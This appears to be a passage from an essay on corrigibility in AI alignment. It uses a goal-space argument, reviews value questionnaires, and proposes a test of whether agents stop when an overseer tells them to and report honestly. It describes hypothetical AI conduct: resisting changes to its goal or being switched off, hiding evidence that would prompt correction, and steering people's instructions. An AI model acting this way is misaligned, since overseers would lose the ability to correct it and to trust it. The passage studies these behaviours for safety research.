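That last requirement suggests a different target. A developer might not need an AI that shares all human values if the AI reliably lets people correct it, a property safety researchers call *corrigibility*. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, which people could safely leave in charge, and a corrigible AI that wants other things but still doesn't take over.

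A corrigible AI might need to meet only a few requirements, such as accepting changes to its goal, telling its overseers the truth and not acquiring the power to ignore them. With three requirements and *e* = 0.5, an eighth of goal space would be acceptable, as with Yudkowsky's short list of three values. Other mistakes would also do less harm, because people could repair them. If an AI neglected the sixth good, its overseers could add it to the AI's goal.

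However, *e* may be much smaller for these requirements than for others. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, since it would then stop pursuing it. If only 1% of each of the three dimensions were acceptable, the acceptable share of the whole space would be one in a million. But as with other goals, the results of training aren't random, and developers can reward an AI for accepting correction.

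Small errors in corrigibility can also be serious. An AI might accept every correction but hide evidence that would lead people to correct it. It might also encourage people to give only the instructions it prefers. Corrigibility has few parts, but each may be essential, so getting most of them right may not be enough.

The existing questionnaires hardly cover accepting correction. Neither Schwartz's ten values nor Ye and colleagues' instructions include it. Contreras's deference factor sounds closer, but a model could stay within every request and still resist being switched off.

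Mazeika and colleagues came closer by asking models about futures with reversed preferences, but the models only chose between sentences. A direct test would give AI agents a task, have an overseer tell them to stop just before they finish, and record whether they stop and whether they honestly report what they did. Researchers could run this test without knowing how many factors describe the rest of the agents' values.
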